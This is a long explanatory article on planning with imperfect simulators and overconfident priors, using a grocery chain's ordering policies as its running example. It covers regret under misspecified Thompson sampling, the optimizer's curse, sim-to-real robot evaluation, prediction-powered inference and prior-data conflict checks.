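In the first case, the chain uses A whenever it draws model 1. A's results average $4,300, closer to model 2's prediction, so the chain's belief moves towards model 2 and the chain starts using B. B's results average $4,500, closer to model 1's prediction, so the chain's belief moves back towards model 1. Dai and colleagues prove that beliefs in such a case never settle. The chain keeps returning to the worse policy, and its total regret grows in proportion to time.

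In the second case, each policy's results support the model that recommends it. The chain's belief eventually settles on one model, and which one depends on the prior and early luck. If it settles on model 1, the chain keeps using A and loses $200 per store every week.

A broader prior over the same two models would not solve either problem, because both models would still be wrong. No harm results if one model is closer to the truth under both policies and recommends the better policy. With larger sets of models, Dai and colleagues expect beliefs to settle on one model or a small group more often than they cycle among all the models.

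### How much can a wrong prior cost?

Simchowitz and colleagues derived a general limit on the loss from using Thompson sampling with the wrong prior. Let H be the horizon, meaning the number of rounds, and let M be the largest possible difference in average reward between two options. Let ε be the total-variation distance between the wrong prior and the correct one, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. Compared with Thompson sampling from the correct prior, the expected loss over all H rounds is at most:

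2 × H² × ε × M

After any number of rounds, the posteriors from the two priors differ by at most 2ε on average, so the probability that the planner's choice changes is at most 2ε per round. Over H rounds, the probability that the wrong prior changes any choice is at most 2Hε. If it does, the planner can lose at most M in each of the H rounds.

This limit is useless for the chain. Suppose a well-calibrated prior for A would have had a standard deviation of $1,000 instead of $200, with the same mean. The two priors differ most in the probability that A's average lies within about $366 of $5,000, which is 93 percent under the narrow prior and 29 percent under the well-calibrated one, so ε is about 0.65. The limit is then 1.3 × H² × M, which exceeds the largest possible loss over H rounds, H × M, from the first week. The version of the result that covers normal priors has extra terms for extreme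 values, which make the limit even larger. Counting the error in B's prior also increases it.

Over 52 weeks, the limit would be informative only if ε were below about 1 percent. For ε to be that small, even with a single policy and the right prior mean, the stated standard deviation would have to be within about 2 percent of the correct one. Simchowitz and colleagues considered a learner that faces many similar tasks and estimates the prior from earlier ones. Such a learner can reduce ε by collecting more tasks, although reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many. A planner with one simulator and no record of its past errors can't do this.

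Even when the limit is too large to be useful, the chain may lose less than it allows. But Simchowitz and colleagues show that the H² can't be removed from the limit in general. They construct pairs of priors for which the loss is close to H²ε/2, in problems with far more options than rounds and a very small ε.

#### An example in which regret does not fade

Cai and colleagues measure the error in the prior with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. This is the average logarithm of how much more probable the correct prior makes the truth than the wrong prior does. If rewards lie between zero and one and there are K options, their limit on the average regret per round over T rounds is:

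√(K × ln K / 2T) + √(K × KL divergence / 2)

The first term shrinks as T grows, but the second doesn't. For each of the chain's two policies, replacing a well-calibrated standard deviation of $1,000 with $200 gives a KL divergence of about 10.4. The second term is then about 3.2, which exceeds the maximum possible loss per round of 1.

Cai and colleagues give an example in which the regret can persist. In a simple version, a learner chooses repeatedly between a safe option, which succeeds half the time, and a risky one, whose success rate is equally likely to be 3/4 or 1/4. The learner's prior wrongly gives the 3/4 rate a probability of only 1/T².

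With T = 1,000 rounds, the prior probability that the risky option has the 3/4 rate is one in a million. Thompson sampling selects the risky option only if it draws that rate, so the probability that it does so at least once in 1,000 rounds is at most one in a thousand. The learner will almost certainly choose the safe option in every round. In the half of cases where the risky option is the good one, the learner loses a quarter of a success per round, so the average regret is about 0.125 per round. With 10,000 rounds, the prior probability is one in a hundred million, and the average regret per round is still about 0.125.

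Very little data would correct this mistake. Each success on the risky option triples the odds that it is the good one, and each failure divides them by three. If the option is good, about 25 trials would typically overturn odds of a million to one against it, but the learner doesn't run those trials.

Classical results show that Thompson sampling's average regret goes to zero under any fixed prior that gives the truth some chance. Cai and colleagues explain that their example is compatible with these results because it makes the prior worse as the horizon grows, while the classical results keep the problem fixed. If the prior probability stayed at one in a million, the regret per round would eventually fade. But the learner would first try the risky option after about a million rounds on average, so a planner with 1,000 rounds would almost certainly see no benefit.

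### The price of confidence

Shufaro and colleagues, whose chemotherapy simulation showed the benefits of a good prior, also calculated a minimum cost for a confident wrong one. Suppose the prior gives most of its probability to one wrong option out of K. Let L₀ be the natural logarithm of the odds that the prior gives this option over the best one. Let Δ be the difference in success rate between the two, and let δ be the chance of error that the learner will accept when finally naming the best option. In the hardest problem of this kind, the regret up to that point is at least:

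((1 − δ) × L₀ + 2 × ln(1/(2.4δ)) − 1) / (4 × ln((1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ)))

This applies to any learner that is more likely to choose an option with a higher posterior probability of being the best, such as a learner that uses Thompson sampling.

In their example, a doctor chooses among the simulation's eight doses of the cancer drug 5-fluorouracil. The prior gives 80 percent probability to a dose that is wrong for this patient and spreads the other 20 percent evenly over the remaining seven. The odds against the best dose are 28 to 1, and L₀ is 3.33. With Δ = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the minimum regret is about 6.02, or about 30 treatment cycles at a dose that succeeds 20 percentage points less often than the best one. Accepting a 10 percent chance of error halves this to about 15 cycles.

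Most of the roughly 30 cycles come from requiring 99 percent certainty. A doctor with no initial preference among the doses (L₀ = 0) would still need at least about 20. The wrong prior adds the other 10. If it gave the wrong dose 99.9 percent instead of 80 percent, the total would rise to about 47. The simulated patients received only 12 cycles each, so all three totals exceed a whole course of treatment.

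The amount of real data needed to overcome a prior rises with the logarithm of the prior odds. Under a normal prior, the log-odds against a distant value rise with 1/variance, just as the chain's prior weight does. Cutting the chain's standard deviation from $1,000 to $200 therefore multiplied both by 25, raising the log-odds against $4,000 from 0.5 to 12.5.

The same factor appears in a result about tuning machine-learning models. Successive halving is a method that tests many settings briefly, drops the worse half, tests the rest for longer, and repeats this until one remains. Hennig, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization*, add a normal prior for each setting's final score and calculate a testing budget that is enough to find a nearly best setting. If the prior favours a worse setting, the required budget rises by:

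2 × rounds × (noise variance / prior variance) × (false lead in the prior / true difference)

This is the chain's formula for 150 store-weeks, apart from the factor of 2 × rounds and some differences in how noise is measured. The penalty is inversely proportional to the prior variance, so it disappears as the prior widens. It increases a budget that is enough to guarantee success, but a search may need less in practice.

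### Tests with deliberately wrong priors

Hennig and colleagues tested their method on 256 settings with a prior that reversed the true ranking, giving the worst settings the highest expected scores. On an artificial problem, ordinary successive halving used 1,150 evaluations, and an accurate ranking cut this to 256. The reversed ranking didn't reduce the number of evaluations, but it did little harm. Their method can stop an ordinary run early but can never extend it, so a bad prior can't raise the number of evaluations above the usual budget.

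One of their own tests casts doubt on their conclusion that misleading priors cannot make performance worse than having no prior. When they built the method into Hyperband, which runs successive halving several times with different budgets, the reversed ranking reduced the chance of finding a nearly best setting to about 12 percent, while the other priors gave largely similar results. A cap on the budget limits the resources the search uses, but it doesn't ensure that the search finds the right answer.

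Shufaro and colleagues deliberately biased the calibration of their simple drug model in both directions. Over 11 treatment cycles, the regret of Thompson sampling with the model's prior rose only from 1.66 to 1.83, compared with about 3 without the prior. For a doctor who followed the model's initial recommendation without learning from the results, regret rose from 1.83 to as much as 3.60.

So a biased simulator can still provide a useful prior if the planner keeps learning. But Shufaro and colleagues based this prior on a calibration study of simulated patients, not on the model's own confidence. They used the study to estimate how likely each dose was to be the best one, given the model's recommendation. Unlike the chain's $200, the prior's confidence therefore reflected how reliable the recommendations had been.

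## Choosing the policy that scores best in simulation

So far the grocery chain has compared two policies chosen in advance. But simulating a week takes very few resources, so a planner can score dozens or thousands of policies and adopt the one with the highest score, called the simulator-optimal policy. Every score contains some error, and a policy is more likely to rank first if its error raises its score. The top-ranked policy therefore tends to earn less than its score, even if the scores are right on average.

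### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In its simplest example, a decision maker chooses among three options that are all worth zero. The estimates are unbiased, with an error standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With ten such options the average shortfall would be 1.54, and with a thousand, 3.24.

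The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ more, because the option that scores highest is then often the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their original figures for this case, which were too low. If the true values of three options are one error standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the expected disappointment falls to 0.07 and the decision maker picks the best option 98 percent of the time.

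The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that the effect is general. Let μ be an option's true value and v its estimate. Let k be the option with the highest estimate and m the option that is truly best. Then:

μₖ − vₖ ≤ μₖ − vₘ ≤ μₘ − vₘ

The first step holds because k has the highest estimate, and the second because m has the highest true value. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the surprise on the left averages zero or less. This average is strictly negative whenever there is some chance of picking the wrong option.

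Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) stresses that the curse is excessive optimism about the value of the chosen option, and that the choice itself may still be good. If the estimates are equally reliable and the planner knows nothing else, the option with the highest estimate is still the best pick. The optimism does harm when the planner uses the forecast to make another decision, such as whether to skip a pilot or replace a policy that has a long record of real results.

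### The Bayesian correction and the variance it needs

Bayes' rule can remove the optimism. In the earlier sections the simulator supplied the prior and real trials supplied the data. Here the simulator's scores are the data, and the prior describes how much policies of this kind differ in reality. Suppose the true values of the candidate policies have a standard deviation of τ around their average, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of σ. If a policy scores s above average, the normal update puts its expected true value above average at:

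s × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The fraction shrinks every score towards the average, and it shrinks noisy scores more. The correction works because the planner picks the winner using only the scores. Once the scores are known, learning which policy won adds no information about its true value. The winner's shrunken score is therefore still the average of the true values it might have, and the average surprise is zero.

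This argument has exceptions. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe a company that tests one change to its product several times and estimates the effect only from the tests that passed. The company needs a further adjustment because its estimate leaves out the data from the other tests.

The correction also needs the right σ. Suppose the chain scores ten ordering policies whose true weekly profits have a standard deviation of $500. The simulator's errors have a standard deviation of $1,000, but its stated σ is $200. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(500² + 1,000²), or $1,118. The highest of ten normal draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about $1,720 above the average policy.

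| | Chain uses the stated $200 | Chain uses the correct $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the score that remains after shrinking | 86% | 20% |
| Forecast for the winner, above average | $1,480 | $340 |
| What the winner earns, above average | $340 | $340 |
| Expected disappointment | $1,140 | $0 |

The simulator is still of some use, because a policy picked at random would earn nothing above average. A planner who knew the true values would earn about $770 above average. But if years of real results showed that the chain's current policy earns $1,000 more than the average candidate, a chain relying on the stated variance would still replace it with the winner and lose $660 per store per week.

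In practice the chain may not know how much the policies really differ and may try to estimate this from the scores. It would subtract the stated error variance from the variance of the scores and conclude that the true values have a standard deviation of about $1,100. It would then keep 97 percent of the winner's score and forecast about $1,670, which is even worse.

Mudd and colleagues apply this kind of shrinkage to randomized experiments at Meta. They can trust their σ because they calculate each experiment's sampling error from its own data. Their method also shrinks extreme estimates less, to preserve the few effects that really are large. This would backfire with a simulator that understates its variance, because an extreme score is the one most likely to come from a large error. Applied to the chain's winner with the stated $200, their formula gives a forecast of about $1,640.

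In the ten-policy example, the misstated variance makes the forecast wrong but doesn't change which policy ranks first, because the chain shrinks every score by the same fraction. It can also lead the chain to choose a worse policy if the simulator is more reliable for some policies than for others. Suppose a familiar policy scores $600 above average with an error standard deviation of $200, and an unusual one scores $1,500 above average with an error standard deviation of $1,000. Correct shrinking gives $517 for the familiar policy and $300 for the unusual one. If the simulator reports an error standard deviation of $200 for both, the chain expects $1,293 from the unusual policy and adopts it.

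### When the search finds the simulator's faults

In the examples so far, the errors are random, and a second, independent set of estimates would reveal them. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that a planner can use the first set to choose an option and the second to get an unbiased forecast for it. Rerunning the simulator with new random numbers can reveal Monte Carlo error in this way, but not a fault in the simulator's equations.

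An optimizer makes such faults more dangerous because it keeps adjusting a policy to raise its score, instead of choosing from a fixed list. A higher score can come from a better policy or from a larger error, and the optimizer uses only the score, which does not distinguish the two. The overestimate then depends on the largest fault the search can reach, which may be far larger than the typical error.

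*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) constructs a case in which a nearly perfect model fails completely. Suppose the chain's profit rises in a straight line with order size, reaches $5,000 at 99 percent of the largest possible order, and then falls to zero at the maximum. The chain has unlimited data from randomly chosen order sizes and fits a straight line through the origin. The line is off by at most $75 for 99 percent of order sizes. But it keeps rising all the way to the maximum, so the optimizer picks the largest order, predicts a profit of $4,975 and earns nothing.

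With unlimited data, the stated variance would be zero. Fitting a second line to fresh data would give the same line and the same forecast. Penalising policies whose predictions are uncertain would not help either, because this model shows no uncertainty where it fails. Bastani and colleagues express the general problem in an equation:

predicted value = real value + average error over the actions that the new policy chooses

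The usual accuracy tests measure the average error over the actions that past policies chose. A model can therefore pass them all and still be badly wrong about the new policy.

They then tested how large the problem could be in a realistic setting, the placement of refugees in US cities. They generated artificial data in which no placement policy could raise the overall employment rate, trained prediction models on 33,000 artificial refugees, and used each model to assign 1,000 others to 43 locations. One type of model, which earlier researchers had used on real refugee data, predicted a gain of around 60 percent. Published estimates of the gain from such policies range from 22 to 75 percent.

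The researchers also retrained the models on resampled data, much as the chain draws new demand parameters. This reduced the false gain for two types of model but not for the third, whose simple equations reproduced the same errors each time. Bastani and colleagues say their experiment does not show that the real placement policies fail. After hearing their criticism, the designers of one policy used real outcomes to establish its gains.

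The practice they criticise is common. They found 55 papers published in *Management Science* over the past decade that estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported the improvement. All but two calculated the improvement with a model, and 35 used the same model that had produced the decision.

#### Robots that slid along walls

*Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) reports an early measurement of this problem on a real robot. The team scanned a laboratory room in 3D, built a replica of it in the simulator Habitat, and tested nine trained navigation policies in 405 runs in the replica and 405 on a real wheeled robot. In simulation, all but one of the policies reached the goal almost every time. On the robot, their success rates varied widely, and the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18.

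Much of the gap arose because the simulated robot slid along walls when it hit them, while the real robot stopped on contact. Training had rewarded some policies for cutting corners by sliding. When the researchers turned sliding off, the correlation rose to 0.844. On a second measure, which also accounts for how direct the route is, the simulator put five of 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order, down from nine.

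The researchers found this setting by trying 22 combinations of sliding and motor noise on the same policies and rooms. The 0.844 is therefore the best of 22 scores and may be somewhat too high. But the improvement has a clear physical reason, so most of it is probably real.

### How well simulators rank robot policies

Robot researchers have since turned to learned world models, which are video models that generate what a robot's camera would see after each action. A planner can run a policy inside such a model without building a physics simulator. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines the main goal of such evaluation as agreement with real outcomes, including the real ranking of the policies. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), researchers usually measure this agreement with a correlation, or with a score that counts each pair of policies in the wrong order and gives more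 weight to pairs that differ more in reality.

Simulated scores vary widely in how well they predict real performance. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found a correlation of −0.475 between results on a standard simulated benchmark and on real robots, but 0.895 when the simulation copied the real experiment's conditions. A world model's speed setting can also matter. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared three robot policies on 17 tasks in five world models. When the models generated video in only two steps, which is faster but cruder, those trained only to reconstruct images ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real order. The models whose training also involved changes over time kept the right order.

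World models also tend to be too optimistic. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality. This optimism seems to raise the scores of bad policies more than those of good ones, so it can distort the ranking. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), existing models often showed a robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. On the paper's fitted line, a policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time in reality scores about 18 percent in simulation, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores about 91 percent.

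Extra training cut the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. However, the test used a physics simulator in place of the real world, and the world models were given fixed sequences of actions. The policies never received the generated images, so the test could not show what happens when a policy responds to a false one.

The choice of policies for a test can also make a simulator look better than it is. *OSCAR* (2026) used a world model to evaluate seven policies from RoboArena, a project in which many laboratories test the same robot policies, and found a significant correlation with real results. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven RoboArena policies with a different world model and also found a high correlation. But one policy did far worse than the rest in the real world, averaging about 0.05 while the others scored between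 0.35 and 0.46. Without that policy, the correlation fell to 0.05. *OSCAR*'s seven policies included the same outlier, which may explain part of its result.

Badithela and colleagues also report six correlations between simulated and real results for a set of manipulation tasks. The correlations range from −0.55 to 0.997, but each is based on only three policies, so chance can produce almost any value.

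A planner usually needs to distinguish between several good policies, at least one of which may have been optimized in the same simulator. The published tests provide little evidence about that case. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a modelling fault.

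### Correcting the simulated average with real trials

A planner can use a simulator without having to trust it. One method, prediction-powered inference, starts from a simple identity:

real average = simulated average + average of (real − simulated)

Simulation can supply the first term cheaply. The second term is the simulator's average error, and the planner can estimate it from paired trials, in which the same case runs both in reality and in the simulator. If f is a simulated result and Y a real one, the estimate is:

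estimate = mean of f over N simulated cases + mean of (Y − f) over n paired cases

Suppose the simulator predicts an average of $5,000 for policy A across all the chain's stores. The chain then tries A for 25 store-weeks at randomly chosen stores and simulates the same stores and weeks. The simulated results average $5,100 and the real ones $4,150, so the correction is −$950 and the estimate is $4,050. This is $100 below the plain average of the real results because, in simulation, the chosen stores averaged $100 more than the chain as a whole.

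If the simulator is too high by any fixed amount, the first term rises by that amount and the second falls by the same amount. More generally, the estimate is unbiased however bad the simulator is, as long as both sets of cases come from the same population. The quality of the simulator affects only the variance:

variance = variance of f / N + variance of (Y − f) / n

With enough simulated cases the first part almost disappears. The method then beats the plain average of the real results only if Y − f varies less than Y does. If real and simulated store-weeks both have a standard deviation of $2,000, this requires a correlation above 0.5 between them:

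| Correlation between real and simulated store-weeks | Standard error after 25 paired store-weeks | Number of unpaired store-weeks with the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $179 | 125 |
| 0.7 | $310 | 42 |
| 0.5 | $400 | 25 |
| 0.2 | $506 | 16 |

This correlation is measured across weeks and stores under one policy. The ranking studies measure correlation across policies, and a simulator can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

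#### A test with real objects

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a robot arm that picks up objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. One of their policies had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they wanted to know how well it would handle other objects.

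With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the correlation was 0.72. The 90 percent confidence interval for the policy's average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Getting an interval that narrow without simulation would have required over 25 percent more real trials. For a second, more general policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving in real trials was about 20 percent. Adding more simulated objects helped only up to a point, because the uncertainty about the correction depends on the number of real trials.

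The researchers then dropped the hardest of the four starting positions from the second policy's test. The correlation fell from 0.59 to about −0.05, and the simulator no longer helped. It had apparently predicted that one position was harder than the others, but not which objects would be difficult. The intervals became wider than those from real trials alone, but not misleading.

The guarantee for these intervals holds when the real and simulated objects come from the same population. In this experiment, the additional objects came from online libraries of 3D models. The researchers removed types of object with no real counterpart, but the match was only approximate.

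In theory, the best weight reduces the simulator's influence when the correlation is low, so that the simulator never makes the estimate less precise. But the planner has to estimate that weight from the same few pairs. When the researchers tested a method of this kind, its intervals contained the true average less often as they added simulated cases. They therefore also offer a cautious version of their own method, which reserves part of the allowed error for an interval based only on real trials.

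#### Using past decisions

A related method works with historical records if past decisions were random and the planner knows their probabilities. For each past case, the planner takes the model's prediction for the action that the new policy would choose. If the past decision was that same action, the planner adds the model's error divided by the action's probability. Bastani and colleagues note that the result is unbiased with any model, and that a bad model only widens the interval. But with 43 possible locations for each refugee, few past placements match the new policy, so the interval can be too wide to be useful. The grocery chain could not apply this method to its sales records because its managers did not order at random.

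Both methods assume that the planner chose the policy before looking at the real data. If the chain corrects the scores of ten policies and then adopts the one with the highest corrected score, the optimizer's curse returns. For ten equally good policies with standard errors of $400, the highest estimate would be about $615 too high on average. But this error comes from sampling, and the chain can calculate the sampling variance from the real trials, so it can now apply the Bayesian correction.

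### Ranking policies with AnyRank

Badithela and colleagues introduced AnyRank, a method for choosing among several policies, in October 2026. It compares every pair of policies on real hardware and limits the probability of getting any pair wrong, usually to 10 percent. It divides this allowed error probability among the pairs. A pair with a larger share needs less evidence to decide, and once the trials decide a pair, its share goes to the undecided pairs.

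The simulator decides only how to divide the budget at the start. If dᵢ is the simulated difference between the two policies in pair i, the pair's share is:

shareᵢ = total budget × exp(γ × dᵢ) / sum of exp(γ × dⱼ) over all pairs

The setting γ determines how much the simulator affects each pair's share, and at γ = 0 all shares are equal. Suppose three policies have simulated success rates of 60, 50 and 45 percent, and γ is 10. The pair 15 points apart then gets about 5.1 percent, the pair 10 points apart gets 3.1 percent, and the pair 5 points apart gets 1.9 percent. Easy pairs get larger shares because they should need few trials, so their shares soon pass to the hard pairs.

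After that, only real trials count as evidence. A bad simulator can give large shares to the wrong pairs and waste trials, but it cannot raise the probability of a wrong ranking above the limit. The proof requires the researchers to fix the shares before the first trial. It also assumes that conditions stay the same across trials, so drift during the experiment could still cause errors.

One test of this protection was a task in which robots put a carrot in a bowl. The correlation between the policies' results in the world model and in reality was only 0.18. AnyRank needed 130 real trials to rank the policies, slightly more than without the simulator. In a towel-folding task the correlation was 0.89, and the simulator reduced the number of trials from 204 to 195.

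So a bad simulator does little harm, but a good one saves only about 4 percent. The paper's headline saving of up to 50 percent is relative to a standard method that splits the budget and never reallocates any of it. AnyRank saved a similar amount without a simulator, so the saving comes mainly from how it reuses its budget.

Relying more heavily on the simulator slightly increased the gain but also increased the risk. The most extreme version gives the whole budget to the pair that looks easiest, then moves on to the next. It needed only 188 trials for the towel task, but with the seven RoboArena policies it got stuck on pairs that the trials could not separate and settled fewer pairs than the ordinary version.

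Even the ordinary version may not produce a complete ranking. After 5,106 real evaluations of the RoboArena policies, it had identified the worst two and left the other five tied. The grocery chain would have the same problem. If A really earns $4,000 and B earns $4,400, a standard test with a 10 percent error rate would need about 330 store-weeks of each policy to have a 90 percent chance of detecting the difference. A chain that can run only 25 store-weeks will usually get an inconclusive result, and will still have to choose between A and B using some prior.

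## Testing the prior against real data

Twenty-five store-weeks are usually too few to show whether policy A or policy B earns more, but they can show that the simulator's prediction for A is suspect. Suppose A averages $4,000 in those weeks, $1,000 less than the simulator predicted. The grocery chain's estimate for A falls only to $4,800, so A still looks better than B at $4,400. But the chain can also calculate how surprising this result would be if its prior were right. Statisticians call this calculation a prior predictive check and a very surprising result a prior-data conflict.

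### The prior predictive check

The statistician George Box set out the reasoning in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). A Bayesian model gives a joint probability to the data and the parameters, and Box split it into two factors:

P(data and parameters) = P(data) × P(parameters given data)

The planner uses the factor on the right, the posterior, for estimation. The posterior spreads belief over the values the model allows, even if all of them fit badly. The other factor, P(data), describes what data the planner should have expected before any trial, so comparing it with the real data can expose a bad model. Box (1982) argued that Bayes' rule completely solves estimation, but that this kind of criticism needs a frequentist justification, meaning one based on how often such data would occur if the model were right.

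Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, narrowed Box's check so that it tests only the prior. They proved that only the part of the data that carries information about the parameter matters for this purpose. For policy A, that is the average profit. If the prior is right, the trial average should scatter around the predicted value with this variance:

predictive variance = prior variance + noise variance / n

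For A after 25 store-weeks, the variance is 200² + 2,000²/25, or 200,000, so the standard deviation is $447. The $1,000 gap is 2.24 standard deviations. If the prior were right, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 2.5 percent of the time. This p-value is below the usual 5 percent threshold, so the chain should doubt its prior.

With average luck, the check crosses the threshold after 19 store-weeks, while the chain would not switch to B until about 150. The table allows for good and bad luck, assuming that A really earns $4,000 and that the chain runs the check once, at the stated time.

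| Store-weeks of A | Chance that the check raises an alarm | Chance that A's estimate has fallen below B's |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | under 0.1% |
| 25 | 62% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 87% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 99% | 16% |
| 150 | over 99% | 50% |

As trials accumulate, the noise term shrinks toward zero, and the p-value comes to depend only on how many prior standard deviations separate the prediction from the truth. For policy A that number is five, so the p-value eventually falls below one in a million. If A really earned $4,700, the number would be 1.5, and the p-value would settle at about 13 percent. A prior with a standard deviation of $1,000 would not conflict with the data from the 25 store-weeks, because it allows for errors as large as the one observed.

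The same check works for beliefs about transitions, and *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) applies it to Dirichlet priors. In the earlier example, the simulator predicted an empty shelf in 70 percent of weeks, with a concentration of 50, and the shelf ended up empty in four of ten real weeks. Under that prior, the probability of getting a count no more probable than four is about 10 percent, which is not low enough to indicate a conflict between the prior and the data.

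Theimer (2022), in *Bayesian Model Checking*, shows how a system can pass despite poor real results if the prior isn't checked. In his example, the system must succeed more than 90 percent of the time, and the tester must be at least 90 percent sure that it does. The tester's prior is equivalent to 99 past successes and one failure. If only 68 of 80 real trials (85 percent) succeed, the posterior mean is still 93 percent and the system passes. Box's check rejects this prior, and would reject it after only 20 trials with the same success rate.

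### Is the prior wrong, or the model of the noise?

The check on A assumes that the chain's outcome model, its description of how single weeks scatter around the average, is right. Here the model is that store-weeks vary independently with a standard deviation of $2,000. Evans and Moshonov advise testing the outcome model first, because checking the prior makes no sense if that model is wrong.

Suppose the chain ran all 25 trials in the same week, and profits at different stores in a given week have a correlation of 0.2 because they share the same weather. The predictive standard deviation is then about $980 instead of $447, and a gap of at least $1,000 would occur about 31 percent of the time. If the chain had treated the trials as independent, it would have blamed the simulator for a gap that shared weather could explain.

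To test the outcome model, the chain needs a feature of the data that does not depend on A's average, such as the spread between store-weeks. If the true standard deviation is $2,000, the standard deviation of 25 results should fall between about $1,440 and $2,560 in 95 percent of trials. But a storm that lowers profits at every store by the same amount leaves the spread between them unchanged, so the chain would need to run A in several weeks to detect it.

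### Coverage of past forecasts

A planner who has used the simulator before can also check how often real results fell within its stated intervals. Suppose the chain has introduced ten policies and run each for 400 store-weeks, so it knows their real averages with a standard error of $100. Combining this with the simulator's stated uncertainty of $200 gives 95 percent intervals that extend about $440 either side of each prediction.

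If the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of $1,000, only about a third of the real averages will fall inside these intervals. Three or more misses out of ten are almost certain in that case, but would happen only about 1 percent of the time if the stated variance were right and the errors were independent. The chain can also estimate the true error variance by averaging the squares of the gaps and subtracting the sampling variance. That estimate could set the width of the prior for A before the chain has any data on A.

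The record is also biased, because it covers only policies that the chain adopted. If the chain chose them for their high simulated scores, the optimizer's curse makes their shortfalls larger than those of ordinary candidates. The record is then a better guide to the shortfall of the next policy chosen this way than to that of an average policy.

The calibration tests often included in software for fitting simulators use only simulated observations, as *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) explains. They can show that the fitting procedure recovers the parameters of simulated worlds, but not that the real world resembles any of them.

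### Tests from simulation-based inference

Simulation-based inference methods estimate a simulator's parameters by comparing simulated data with real data, usually because nobody can write the probability of the data as a formula. Researchers in this field have developed several tests for misspecification.

*Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes a version of Box's check for such simulators. A neural network learns how probable different data sets are under the simulator and its prior. The researcher then simulates many data sets, and the p-value is the share that are less probable than the real one. The paper warns against reading the p-value as the probability that the model is wrong.

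A posterior predictive check instead fits the parameters to the real data, reruns the simulator at the fitted values, and compares the output with the same data. If the check fails, it cannot show whether the simulator is wrong or the fitting went badly. It is also more lenient, because fitting has already moved the simulator's output towards the data. For policy A, measuring the gap from the updated estimate of $4,800 would raise the p-value from 2.5 to about 7 percent, and the check would no longer flag a problem.

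Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering*, describe tests on a simulator that turns five cosmological parameters into artificial maps of more than 100,000 galaxies. The researchers had trained neural networks on 20,000 of these maps to infer the parameters. They then tested the networks on three sets of new maps:

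- 500 maps from the same simulator.
- 500 maps from a version with a different method for finding clumps of dark matter and a simpler rule for placing galaxies in them.
- 1,000 maps from a different simulation of gravity, with another method for finding clumps.

The networks' estimates of how unevenly matter is spread were biased on maps from the two alternative simulators. On the real galaxy survey, networks that had done equally well in training gave clearly different estimates, which suggested that the real data lay outside the range of the training maps. Pierre and colleagues discarded the measurements that differed between simulators and adjusted the real data to fall within that range. The estimates then became consistent.

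The grocery chain could copy the test with alternative simulators without running any real trials. It would build a second demand model on different assumptions, generate sales from it, and see whether the first model still leads to a good policy. This can reveal only errors that the two models do not share.

Pierre and colleagues also point out that researchers cannot detect misspecification from a single observation that falls inside the simulator's range. Whether an observation looks unusual also depends on how researchers summarise it. Two quantities can each look normal even though their combination would never occur in the simulator, as when a store sells out early and still throws away a lot of food.

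Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) keeps the parameter values whose simulated data come close to the real data. *Model Misspecification in ABC* (2017) compares this basic method with a version that also adjusts the kept values by regression, because the two tend to disagree when the simulator is wrong. In an example where the researchers knew the model was wrong, the comparison detected the error in 91 percent of repetitions when the data had a variance of 2, and in 97 percent when the variance was 3. Comparing other quantities gave detection rates from 83 to 99 percent.

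Misspecification is harder to detect in flexible simulators. A demand model with dozens of adjustable parameters, for example, can match past sales even if it leaves out something important. In simulated regression tasks, *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) found that its test became more powerful with more data, but that detection was harder when the model had many parameters to fit.

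### Detecting bad priors during a search

*DisCoMBO* (Seng, Wittelsbach and Kersting, 2026) adds a conflict check to an optimizer, a program that searches for the best settings of a system that takes a lot of time or money to test, trying them one at a time. A user can give the optimizer a prior that favours certain settings. The optimizer fits a probability model to the results so far and draws a suggestion from the user's prior. It then scores the suggestion from 0 to 1 on how well it fits the settings that the model associates with the best result so far, and discards it if the score is below a threshold. As a second safeguard, the chance of using the prior at all shrinks by 10 percent each round, so after 22 rounds it is less than a tenth of its starting value.

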